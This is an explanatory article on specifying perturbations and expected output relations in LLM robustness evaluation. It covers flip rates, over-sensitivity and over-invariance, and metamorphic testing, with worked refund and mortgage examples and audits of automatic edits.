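# Specifying expected responses to input perturbations in LLM evaluation

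## What does a sensitivity score measure, and why does it need a stated expectation?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. The reply depends on the wording of the prompt, and evaluators want to know how much each part affects the reply. To find out, they edit a prompt by a stated procedure, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. The edit is called a perturbation, the original text is the source input, and the edited text is the perturbed input.

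A sensitivity score condenses many such comparisons into one number. Where the output is a category, such as *grant* or *deny*, the simplest score is the flip rate, the share of items whose category differs between the two inputs:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is the source input of item $i$, $x_i'$ is the perturbed input, and the term in the sum equals 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. If 20 of 100 pairs differ, the flip rate is 20%. The formula measures only how often the outputs differ, so the evaluator has to specify separately whether they should have.

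### Outputs vary without any edit

A model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Usually it then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next step. The conversion from scores $z_i$ to probabilities $p_i$ contains a setting $T$, the temperature:

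$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. These options have raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature $T = 1$, the system looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869. At $T = 2$, it falls to 0.453 and the probability of denial rises to 0.079, so the system denies the same request about four times as often as at $T = 1$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token.

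Temperature acts on each token separately, and its effect on whole replies is less orderly. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a small language model for which raising the temperature, over part of the range, narrows the spread of complete outputs. Greedy decoding, meanwhile, does not guarantee identical replies. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining variation to details of software and hardware. On a shared server, for instance, other requests processed in the same batch can slightly shift the probabilities. Some of the flips in any sensitivity score would therefore have occurred without an edit, and measuring how many requires repeated runs of the unedited input.

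### The same flip rate, two opposite faults

In this invented example, which ignores random variation, a shop uses a model to decide refund requests. The rule is to grant a refund if the customer bought the item no more than 30 days ago and to deny it otherwise. An evaluator collects 100 requests for items bought 20 days ago, and the model correctly grants them all.

Edit A adds an emotional story to each request, in which the customer has lost a job and has a sick child at home. The purchase date doesn't change and the rule doesn't consider hardship, so the decision should stay *grant*. Edit B leaves out the story and changes the purchase date from 20 to 40 days ago, so the decision should change from *grant* to *deny*. Suppose the flip rate is 20% under both edits.

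| | Edit A: story added | Edit B: 20 days becomes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under the rule | stays *grant* | turns from *grant* to *deny* |
| Decisions that flip | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Violations | the 20 that flipped | the 80 that did not flip |
| Fault | over-sensitivity | over-invariance |

Under Edit A, 20 customers lose a refund that the rule entitles them to. This is over-sensitivity, where the output changes although the stated expectation is that it should not. Under Edit B, the 20 flips are correct, and the errors are the other 80 cases, where the shop pays refunds that its rule does not allow. This is over-invariance, where the output stays the same although it should change. The best possible flip rate is therefore 0% for Edit A and 100% for Edit B. A model that granted every request without reading it would have a flip rate of 0% on both, which is the best possible result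 for Edit A and the worst for Edit B.

The size of an edit does not determine which reading applies. Edit A adds a whole paragraph and Edit B changes a single digit, yet only Edit B should change the refund decision. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify edits by their effect on the correct verdict, and they point out that the classification depends on the question the model has to answer. If the shop had instead asked the model to rate how distressed each customer sounds, the story should change the rating and the date should not.

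The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of a change. If the model had wrongly denied some of the source requests, a few of the flips under Edit B could go from *deny* to *grant*. Those answers would be wrong both before and after the edit, but they would still count as flips. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) adds short explanations of unfamiliar terms to requests that models must assess for safety. It reports the flip rate together with the change in performance to check that the verdicts moved in the right direction.

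Niu and Bansal (2018) tested for both of these faults in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, sorting their edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" strategies. One Should-Change strategy negated the main verb of a message to a technical-support chatbot. They scored the chatbot's replies by how much the technical verbs overlapped with those in a reference reply to the original message. The overlap was 5.94 before the edit and 6.06 after it, so the chatbot went on answering as if the "not" were absent. A robustness test with only Should-Not-Change edits would have missed this.

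Lowering a flip rate can make a system worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that read handwritten digits and had been trained to ignore small changes to the image. Altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, but the overly stable programs still answered 3. One program was mathematically guaranteed to be stable on 87% of test images for edits within a set limit. When the researchers edited images by hand within that limit until people saw a different digit, the program agreed with people on only 12% of them. The experiment used simple images and gives no rate for language models, but any system that learns to ignore a range of edits will make errors if some of those edits change the right answer.

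### The refund design in practice

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) ran an experiment with almost exactly this structure on eight language models. In one of their nine scenarios, a mortgage requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny. One version of the prompt adds a vivid account of housing insecurity. Another adds a neutral passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. A third raises the credit score to 700, which should change the decision to approval.

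Chun and Elkins compared the emotional and neutral versions and found 194 flips in 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%). Slightly under half of the flips favoured the applicant, and they attribute the flips to leftover randomness in sampling. Eight models that had settled on an answer and ignored everything else in the prompt could also produce a rate this low. The altered evidence rules that out, since the models responded correctly to it in 82.2% of 1,946 checks. Four of the financial and medical scenarios reached 97 to 100%, while two academic appeals that depended on the quality of a student's documentation reached only 44.1% and 55.3%. Chun and Elkins attribute these low scores to rules that were hard to interpret. If so, part of the apparent over-invariance comes from an unclear expectation, and the raw percentages may overstate the models' errors.

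A model can be stable under harmless edits and still miss many edits that matter. Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, which grade text written by people or other models, on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict under at least 90% of harmless edits. At those settings, the judges kept the verdict under 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Chen and colleagues liken a judge that passes only the stability test to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They also show that averaging the two figures hides the problem. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, which gives it the same average, 0.5, as a judge that changes its verdict after every edit.

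Papers on quite different tasks raise the same worry. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which adds irrelevant detail to moral dilemmas, acknowledges that a model giving generic, template-like answers would count as perfectly invariant. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) says that models carrying out statistical analyses need "selective invariance", meaning that new data should change the estimate but a hint about the client's preferred conclusion should not.

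### Testing without a known right answer

In the refund case, the rule determines the correct decision for every request, but most uses of language models have no comparable rule. A summary or a piece of advice can take many acceptable forms, and paying people to label millions of outputs costs too much. Software engineers call a mechanism for determining whether an output is correct a test oracle, and they call the lack of a usable one the oracle problem.

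Testing a program by checking an expected relation between its outputs is older than language models. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, illustrated the method with a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a reported distance is the shortest, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the two answers differ, the tester has found an error without knowing the true distance. The check doesn't work in a network of one-way streets, where the two distances may differ. A tester therefore has to derive the relation from knowledge of the problem, as the refund evaluator derives it from the 30-day rule.

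Engineers call such a property a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, who also compiled a catalogue of 191 of them for language tasks, write it as an implication from an input relation $R_i$ to an output relation $R_o$:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

When two inputs satisfy the input relation, the model's outputs should satisfy the expected relation, and a pair of outputs that doesn't is a violation. In the worked example, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The input relation is "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$", and the expected relation is $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Given identical instructions both times, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase.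 These answers can't both be right, so the test reveals an error even before anyone determines that "entailment" is the wrong answer.

Both refund edits fit the formula. For Edit A, the input relation is "the same request with a hardship story added" and the output relation is equality. For Edit B, the input relation is "the same request with the purchase moved from 20 to 40 days ago", and the output relation requires *grant* for the original request and *deny* for the edited one.

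The method can miss errors and raise false alarms. Two outputs can satisfy the relation and both be wrong, since a model can misread a sentence and its paraphrase in the same way. And a violation counts against the model only if the edit satisfied the input relation. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models and found violations in 18% of them on average. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that when his group inspected 937 violations by hand, around 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, caused for example by a paraphrase that had shifted the meaning or by two differently worded outputs that were both acceptable. A raw violation rate on language tasks is therefore not very informative until someone has checked the edits and the comparisons.

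*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known version of this idea in language processing. CheckList takes two of its test types from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the evaluator applies an edit that should not change the prediction; in a directional expectation test, the edit should change the prediction in a known way. The researchers applied both to commercial programs that rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", changed the prediction of Google's program in 20.8% of cases and that of Microsoft's in 7.0%. Appending negative phrases such as "You are lame." should not have raised the sentiment score, but Google's score rose by more than the permitted 0.1 in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%. The programs date from 2019, so these figures are only of historical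 interest. The second test fails a program only if its score rises by more than 0.1, so a program that ignored the insult completely would pass. To catch over-invariance, the evaluator must require a change, as with Edit B, and not just forbid a change in the wrong direction.

### What the evaluator has to declare

Readers can interpret a sensitivity score once the evaluator has stated the edit, what the edit leaves fixed, the expected change in the output, and the procedure for judging that change.

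"Add an emotional story" is too loose a description of an edit because the story could be one sentence or two pages, and the model may respond to its length. The description also needs to state what stays fixed, because an edit can easily change more than its author intended. If the refund customer's story mentions that the parcel arrived two weeks late, it may be unclear when the 30 days began, and Edit A no longer leaves the facts of the case unchanged. Chun and Elkins acknowledge the same risk in lending, where a real hardship story can contain evidence of financial instability. They wrote their stories to contain no facts relevant to the decision.

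The expected change has to specify which aspect of the output should change or stay the same. A model that reads about a sick child may well open its reply with sympathy, which is fine for the shop as long as the decision is the same. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which "good" becomes "excellent" in a film review and the sentiment label should remain *positive*. That expectation is reasonable for a three-way label but would be wrong for a score from 1 to 10, where "excellent" should probably rate higher.

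The last element is the judge, meaning whatever rule, program, person or model turns raw outputs into the verdicts being compared. If the refund model replies that it cannot return the money but will offer store credit, someone must already have decided whether that counts as a grant or a denial. The choice of judge matters even more with free text. Terragni notes that the program his group used to score the similarity of two outputs became, in effect, part of the oracle. Changing the threshold at which two texts count as the same changes the flip rate for the same replies.

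## How should the input change, and what it must leave fixed, be declared and checked?

An evaluator declares an edit so that others can repeat it and recognise cases where it went wrong. A one-line description such as "add a hardship story" is too vague for either purpose.

### The fields of a declared edit

A usable declaration specifies the part of the input the edit changes, the items it applies to, the method that produces it, its size, and what happens to edits that fail a check. The declaration for Edit A, the hardship story in the refund example, could look like this.

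| Field | Declaration for Edit A |
|---|---|
| Part of the input | The customer's message. The refund rule and the instructions stay as they are. |
| Eligible items | Requests that state a purchase date and mention no hardship |
| Method | A named model version writes the story from a stored prompt, and the evaluator saves every story |
| Size | One paragraph of 80 to 100 words at the end of the message |
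| Rejected edits | Discard a story that mentions dates, delivery or the state of the goods, try once more, then drop the item and report the number dropped |

The first field needs care because an input usually has several parts. Cho and colleagues divide it into a text and the instructions for handling that text, and they edit only the text. In question answering, the text itself consists of a passage and a question, so they ran three separate tests, editing the passage, the question, or both. A misspelling in a long passage rarely hides the answer, but one in a short question can, as when one of their edits turned "capital" into "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?"

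Many edits are valid for only some items. If a model has to name the relation between two people, swapping their names changes nothing when they are siblings but reverses the relation when one is the other's parent. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) built software for their experiments in *LLMORPH* that lets a tester attach validity conditions to an edit and records in its output file which pairs failed them. When Chun and Elkins extended their tests to immigration decisions, they applied such a condition by hand. They left out rules that allow waivers or rebuttable presumptions (default conclusions that an applicant can overturn), because a personal story can legitimately matter under such rules. Their immigration result therefore doesn't extend to those rules.

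Eligibility can also depend on the model. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small models trained to classify text. For each model, they edited only the items it had classified correctly, so any wrong answer appeared after the edit. Each model was therefore tested on a somewhat different set of items, which readers comparing the models' scores need to know.

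The method can be ordinary code or a language model. Cho and colleagues wrote code for 15 of their 36 edits, such as swapping characters or appending a random sentence, and used the language model Hermes 2 for more complex ones, such as paraphrases. Hermes 2 offered no way to repeat its random choices, so the same prompt could produce a different paraphrase on another run. To make such an edit reproducible, the evaluator therefore has to save the edited texts as well as the model version and the prompt.

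By default, LLMORPH uses the model under test to write the edits too, unless the tester names another model. If two models were compared under that default, each would receive its own paraphrases, and a difference between their scores could come from the paraphrases. Cho and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by giving all three models the same edited texts. However, Hermes 2 wrote those texts and was also one of the three models tested, which they list as a possible source of bias.

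The size of a change can mean the number of characters changed, the length of text added or the strength of what the text expresses. Chun and Elkins wrote their emotional stories at three levels of intensity and in two styles, eloquent and fragmentary. They kept the neutral passages within 10% of the stories' length, which helps separate the effect of emotion from that of a longer prompt.

The last field affects how the score is calculated. Suppose an evaluator generates 1,000 edits, rejects 600 of them and finds 40 flips among the remaining 400. The flip rate is 10% of the accepted edits or 4% of all the edits generated, and both figures are correct as long as the evaluator states the denominator. Items can also drop out later, when a model returns no usable answer. In the experiment by Chun and Elkins, the small model Mistral-7B failed to give a valid response in 24.6% of the neutral cases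 and 17.8% of the emotional ones. It approved 2.6 percentage points fewer requests with an emotional story than with a neutral passage, but the uneven losses could have biased that difference by up to 5.8 points, so they treat this model's result as only suggestive.

### What stays fixed in the input and in the run

An edit can preserve the facts of the task, the answerability of the question or the correct answer, and it can preserve some of these while changing others. Moving the refund customer's purchase from 20 to 25 days ago changes a fact, but the correct decision is still *grant*. Deleting the purchase date leaves every remaining fact true but makes the request impossible to decide. "The meaning stays the same" does not specify which of these properties to check.

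Answerability is easy to overlook because many tests contain only questions with answers. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which geological features glaciers form. The passage doesn't contain the answer, and the instructions tell the model to write "unknown" in that case. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so, but when random extra spaces were added to the input, it answered "cirque". Spaces can't supply the missing information, so the changed answer is a genuine violation. If the edit had instead added a random sentence that happened to describe valleys carved by glaciers, a new answer could have been right.

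The runs on the source and perturbed inputs must also use the same instructions, decoding settings (such as temperature), tools and model version. If the refund model can look up an order, the lookup has to return the same record both times. If the provider replaces the model between the two runs, the comparison measures the effects of both the replacement and the edit.

Changing only the instructions can change a score considerably. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,091 pairs of logically equivalent reasoning problems, using four styles of instruction that differed in whether they included worked examples and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across the four styles, the share of pairs on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers ranged from 18.6% to 26.8%, and the share for DeepSeek Reasoner ranged from 20.5% to 29.4%. The instructions were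 identical within each pair, so each result is a fair measurement of one set-up. The differences between set-ups show that a comparison would be misleading if the instructions changed along with the problem.

Some conditions are outside the evaluator's control. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the providers of the reasoning models did not allow it. In such cases, the declaration should record the setting as unknown or as the provider's default. If the edit targets the instructions, they move from the list of fixed conditions to the field for the edited part, and the other conditions stay on the list.

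### Splitting a prompt into facts and narrative

Chun and Elkins have a compact notation for these distinctions. They describe a decision task as $\mathcal{T}=(X,Y,f^*)$, where $X$ contains the possible facts of a case, $Y$ contains the possible decisions, and $f^*$ assigns the correct decision to each set of facts. A prompt is a pair $P=(x,n)$, where $x$ is the facts and $n$ is the surrounding narrative. The model $M$ turns a prompt into probabilities over the decisions in $Y$.

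A narrative edit replaces $n_0$ with $n_1$ and leaves $x$ alone. A model is stable under it if

$$M(x,n_0)=M(x,n_1)$$

An evidence edit replaces $x$ with $x'$ so that the correct decision changes, $f^*(x)\neq f^*(x')$. In the refund case, $x$ is the purchase date and $n$ is everything else the customer writes, so Edit A changes $n$ and Edit B changes $x$. The equation concerns probabilities, so one pair of differing replies doesn't refute it. The evaluator has to compare how often each decision occurs.

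Chun and Elkins follow this plan in nine scenarios, three each from grade appeals, lending and emergency triage. They wrote each scenario in emotional, neutral and altered-evidence versions, at three levels of emotional intensity and in two writing styles, which gave 162 prompts. They ran these on the eight models at a temperature of 0.7, with 20 repeats planned for each prompt, and got 16,564 valid responses. Their main measure, the approval rate with the emotional story minus the rate with the neutral passage, was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). They had set ±3 points as the limit of a negligible effect, and the whole interval lies within it.

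The main prompts made it easy for the models to separate the story from the case facts, because the story was in its own block, labelled as inadmissible, with rules to ignore it. Real letters and emails have no such boundary, so Chun and Elkins also ran a harder version, in which they deleted the rules about inadmissible stories and placed the story among the case facts. The difference rose to +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They describe this as practically negligible because the estimate is below 3 points. But the interval extends above 3 points, so the harder version does not rule out an effect large enough to matter by their own standard.

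A repeat at temperature zero again gave a difference of −0.1 points, and Chun and Elkins conclude that temperature makes no difference. However, the repeat also changed the models, using six instead of eight and different versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. The conclusion may well be right, but comparing temperatures on the same six models would support it better.

The notation describes each edit but doesn't establish that the description is true. Both authors independently worked out the correct decision for every scenario and agreed on all of them, which confirms $f^*(x)$. Someone still has to read each story to check whether it leaks a fact into the narrative. That is feasible for nine scenarios, but most test suites are far larger and generate their edits automatically.

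### What an audit of automatic edits found

Cho and colleagues ran the largest of these tests and then checked a sample by hand. They took 1,000 items from each of four datasets, covering questions about a passage, inference between two sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the relation between two named entities. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, applying each of 36 metamorphic relations to the tasks it suited. The violation rate averaged 18%, but it ranged from 12% for questions to 32% for relations between entities, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, and from almost zero to 80% across individual metamorphic relations.

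Three of the authors carried out the audit that found about 62% of the inspected violations genuine. The detailed results give a sample of 967 violations, but the introduction gives 937 and a share of around 60%. The introduction also abbreviates "true positive" as "FP", so its figure could be mistaken for the rate of false alarms. The results section makes clear that it is the share of genuine violations.

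Cho and colleagues drew three violations from every combination of model, task and metamorphic relation, regardless of how many violations each combination had produced. The 62% that were genuine is therefore roughly an average over kinds of test, and the share among all violations could differ. They also report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the metamorphic relation and the task. An evaluator who borrows one of these edits would do better to audit it on the task at hand than to apply an average correction.

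The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. The misspelling of "capital", for example, changed the input too much for a test that still required the same answer. Other edits left the meaning unchanged when the test required a different answer. The other main cause was the comparison of outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the comparison program did not treat "unknown" and a similarly worded reply as equivalent. For relations between entities, 24% arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The sentence-inference task had no false alarms from output comparison because its outputs are one of three fixed labels. Only one of the 967 violations came from a test that made no sense for its input.

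Rerunning failed tests did little to separate false alarms from genuine violations in a study by Cho and colleagues. They ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times with exactly the same texts. Of the violations that the auditors had judged genuine, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms.

Repetition would therefore have barely reduced the proportion of false alarms. If 62 of 100 violations are genuine, keeping only those that recur in all ten runs leaves about 13 genuine ones and 9 false alarms, so the genuine share is still close to 60%.

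The near match of 21% and 23% is probably a coincidence, as Cho and colleagues point out, because the figure for false alarms averages two very different kinds. False alarms caused by faulty edits recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, more than twice as often as genuine violations. Those caused by the comparison of outputs recurred in all ten runs only 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the type. This difference makes sense because the wording of a reply varies between runs, and the comparison program judges it correctly on some of them. A faulty edit stays in the text, and a model that reads a question with a different meaning will keep giving a different answer. A violation that recurs every time is therefore good evidence that the two inputs produce different outputs, but the evaluator still has to check the edit to establish that the outputs should have been the same.

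### Edits that are correct by construction

Ideally, an edit's definition guarantees that it preserves what it should. To test a program that squares numbers, a tester can replace $x$ with $-x$ and expect the same result, because $x^2=(-x)^2$ for every number. Cho and colleagues use this example to show that edits to language lack such a guarantee. Different programs will carry out the guideline "Replace keywords with unrelated terms" differently, because somebody has to decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated.

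Some text edits come close to the arithmetical case. In the mortgage scenario, raising the applicant's credit score above the minimum determines the correct decision, provided the other requirements are met. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the procedure controls. If a letter elsewhere in the file still gives the old score, the edited prompt contradicts itself. Swapping upper and lower case throughout a prompt can also change its meaning, since it turns "US" into "us". Code that scrambles one random word per question will, in some questions, scramble a word the answer depends on, even though the code works exactly as specified.

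### Editing the logical form

Zhou and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by editing formulas instead of sentences. Each of their problems has premises and a conclusion, and the model being tested must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. Every problem is written both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. They apply a law of logic to a formula, and a language model translates the result back into English.

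Take the premise that all social media applications have chat features or video features. With $S$, $C$ and $V$ standing for the three properties, the edit is

$$\forall x\,\big(S(x)\rightarrow (C(x)\lor V(x))\big)\;\equiv\;\forall x\,\big(\neg S(x)\lor C(x)\lor V(x)\big)$$

In English, the new premise states that every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features. The two formulas are true in the same circumstances, so whatever followed from the first follows from the second. Replacing words directly does not guarantee this. For example, "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. If "car" is changed to "vehicle", the sentence no longer implies this, so a model that changes its answer to "unknown" is right.

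The translation back into English can still go wrong, and so can the program that extracts the model's answer from its reply. Zhou and colleagues count these errors separately and add them up in a false report rate:

$$\text{false report rate}=\frac{FP_{\text{drift}}+FP_{\text{parse}}}{N}$$

Here $FP_{\text{drift}}$ is the number of violations in which the English had drifted from the formula, $FP_{\text{parse}}$ is the number in which the program misread the reply, and $N$ is the number of violations inspected. A random sample of 360 violations contained 4 cases of drift and 1 parsing error, a combined rate of about 1.4%. Counting the two separately helps an evaluator decide what to fix, since drift calls for a better translation and parsing errors for a stricter output format.

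The 1.4% rate that Zhou and colleagues report is far below the 38% false-alarm rate of Cho and colleagues, but the two audits differed. Cho and colleagues' auditors read every sampled violation. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen the 360 cases for changes in meaning, and people then verified only the 54 it flagged, so the count excludes any drift that GPT-5.4 overlooked in the other 306. Their tests also avoided much of the trouble with comparing outputs, because every answer had to be one of three labels. Editing the formula very probably reduces drift, but how much of the gap it explains is unclear.

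An edit can also preserve logical equivalence without preserving meaning. One of the edits replaces meaningful words throughout a problem with abstract labels, so that an application with chat features becomes an object with property Q. Another adds a plainly false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one". Both preserve what follows from the premises, but no ordinary reader would call the results paraphrases. Edits to the symbols and to the conclusion produced inconsistent answers in 33% and 34% of cases, compared with 16% for edits that reordered, repeated or otherwise rearranged the premises. These inconsistencies violate a declared logical invariance, but an evaluator who had declared only that an ordinary paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged could not count them as violations.

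### Entailment in both directions

Most prompts have no logical form to edit. A common substitute is a program trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Chen and Besenk apply such a program in both directions and keep the lower of the two probabilities:

$$m(x,x')=\min\big(P(x\text{ entails }x'),\;P(x'\text{ entails }x)\big)$$

Checking entailment in only one direction would not be enough. "The customer bought a kettle 20 days ago" entails "The customer bought a kettle", so a check from the source input to the perturbed input would accept an edit that deleted the date. The reverse check would reject that edit, because the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one.

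For the same reason, the two-way check suits paraphrases but not additions. The refund request with a hardship story entails the original request, but the original entails nothing about a lost job, so a strict two-way check would reject every correct instance of Edit A. When an edit adds material, the evaluator needs to determine whether the addition bears on the decision, which can't be determined from entailment between the complete texts.

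The threshold also matters. Chen and Besenk accepted an edit if the lower probability exceeded 0.08, which is lenient. They chose this value by looking at how many violations survived at different thresholds, and they acknowledge that this lets the outcome influence the filter. One of their illustrative edits changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edit has an entailment score of 0.65 and passes their separate test for natural wording, but many readers would say it makes the review less favourable.

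Chen and Besenk compared the filter with human judgment on a sample of edits. Annotators judged that the correct label was preserved in 179 of the 189 edits that passed the entailment check (94.7%) and in 66 of the 108 that failed. (The printed table swaps the two kinds of error, which is inconsistent with the 94.7%.) By this measure, about 82% of the edits were already acceptable before filtering. Filtering raised that figure by about 12 points but discarded 66 acceptable edits.

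That trade-off complicates their most striking result. In one setting, they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, and a small classifier changed its answer in 17.57% of cases. After the entailment and wording checks, the figure was 1.71%. They take the drop as a sign that unfiltered edits greatly exaggerate how brittle models are. That must be partly right, since deleting "superb" from a review can change the verdict the review supports. But filters that discard many valid edits will also discard genuine violations, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

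### Model validators and human annotators

An evaluator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether an edit preserved the declared properties. This is more flexible than an entailment score because the prompt can mention the refund rule or the need to keep a question answerable. Chen and Besenk had the model that wrote each edit report whether it met the requirements, then applied their separate checks. A model that misinterprets a sentence while rewriting it may well repeat the error when checking the result. Chen and Besenk name such shared biases as a risk even with separate checks.

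In the screening by Zhou and colleagues, a strong validator, GPT-5.4, flagged 54 edits, and people confirmed a change of meaning in only 4. If a person reviews every flagged edit, false flags only add reading time. Missed faults distort the result, and reviewing flagged edits can't reveal them. To estimate the misses, an evaluator can have people read a random sample of the unflagged edits, or plant edits designed to change the answer and count how many the validator catches.

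Human readers are the usual reference for all these methods, but they disagree among themselves. The annotators Chen and Besenk recruited online reached a kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), even after the researchers discarded 8 of 92 submissions for failed attention checks. People can also miss a change that matters only under a rule they don't know. A reader unfamiliar with the shop's 30-day limit might accept a story that moves the purchase back by two weeks.

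Annotators' verdicts depend on the question they are asked. Chen and Besenk's annotators judged that 73.7% of edits that just deleted a word preserved the label, but only 19.3% both preserved the label and read naturally. If the declaration promises natural text, most of these edits are invalid. An evaluator interested in hasty typing could keep the unnatural ones, as long as the correct answer is still recoverable.

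Which edits the readers see also matters. Cho and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues audited only pairs that had produced a violation, which is the right sample for counting false alarms. But a faulty edit can also produce a false pass. Suppose a hardship story mentions that the purchase was 40 days ago, and the refund model grants the request both with and without the story. The test records a success because the decision didn't change, but the model should have denied the edited request. To find such cases, the evaluator has to sample pairs that passed as well.

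## What change in the output should be declared?

An evaluation has to specify the expected relation between the outputs before and after the edit, as well as the edit itself. The relation has to be exact enough for two people to look at the same pair of outputs and agree on whether it holds. For example, "the answer should be consistent" is too vague if it leaves open whether a reworded answer passes, as is "the answer should change" without a statement of what it should change to.

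### Kinds of expected relation

Cho and colleagues built their catalogue by searching 1,024 papers and taking 191 relations from the 44 that stated them explicitly. The most common output relation is equivalence, followed by difference. Others specify the direction of the change or the new answer itself. The table lists seven kinds of output relation, with examples from the catalogue for the first five and from the refund case for the last two.

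In the formulas, $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are, $\tau$ is the tolerance (the largest difference that still counts as no change), and $s$ turns an output into a number. The symbol $y'$ is the required new answer, $Q$ is the set of acceptable questions and refusals, and $P$ gives the probability of each output.

| Expected relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answer | $f(x')=f(x)$ | A review's sentiment label after a change of tense |
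| Equivalent answer within a tolerance | $d(f(x'),f(x))\le\tau$ | A free-text answer after the sentences of the passage change order |
| Any difference | $f(x')\neq f(x)$ | The answer to a question after "before" becomes "after" |
| Change in a stated direction | $s(f(x'))>s(f(x))$ | A sentiment score after someone adds positive text |
| Specific new answer | $f(x')=y'$ | "False" for two news items joined together, at least one of them false |
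| Clarification or refusal | $f(x')\in Q$ | A request for the purchase date after the date disappears |
| Unchanged output distribution | $P(\cdot\mid x')=P(\cdot\mid x)$ | A borderline request that gets a refund in 90% of runs with and without a hardship story |

The right relation depends on the task as well as the edit. The catalogue lists a change of tense twice, and the relation is equivalence for sentiment analysis but difference for question answering. This makes sense because "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" can have different answers, while a film review is about as favourable in either tense.

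Requiring identical outputs works when they come from a short list of labels. Two correct free-text answers rarely match word for word, so the evaluator needs a measure of difference and a tolerance. Cho and colleagues used a program to score the similarity of free-text outputs and, after inspecting trial outputs, chose thresholds of 0.8 for similar and 0.4 for dissimilar. The evaluator also has to declare how to count pairs that fall between the thresholds, such as a pair that scores 0.6. Some relations in the catalogue also allow an exception. For example, if an edit replaces the subject of a sentence, the translation should stay the same apart from that word.

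A directional expectation needs a scale, and it can be impossible to meet at the ends of that scale. A review that already scores 10 out of 10 cannot score higher when someone adds praise, so the evaluator should either leave such items out or accept an unchanged score. "Stronger" also doesn't always mean "higher", since adding emphasising adverbs to a negative review should lower its score. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, adding such adverbs produced violations in 14% of cases, and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals did so in 21%.

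The last row of the table gives Chun and Elkins's condition for narrative edits, which is that each decision keeps its probability. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) tests this condition by sampling several replies to each version of the input and comparing the two sets. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) follows the same approach and reports the size of the shift and a p-value, the probability of a shift at least that large if the edit had no effect.

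### Why "any difference" is a weak expectation

Edit B moves the purchase date from 20 to 40 days ago, and the model can only answer *grant* or *deny*. Any change from *grant* is therefore a change to *deny*, so requiring any difference is the same as requiring the correct answer. With more than two possible outputs, the output can change and still be wrong. A model that picks one of five labels at random every time would satisfy "any difference" on 80% of pairs but give the correct new label on only 20%.

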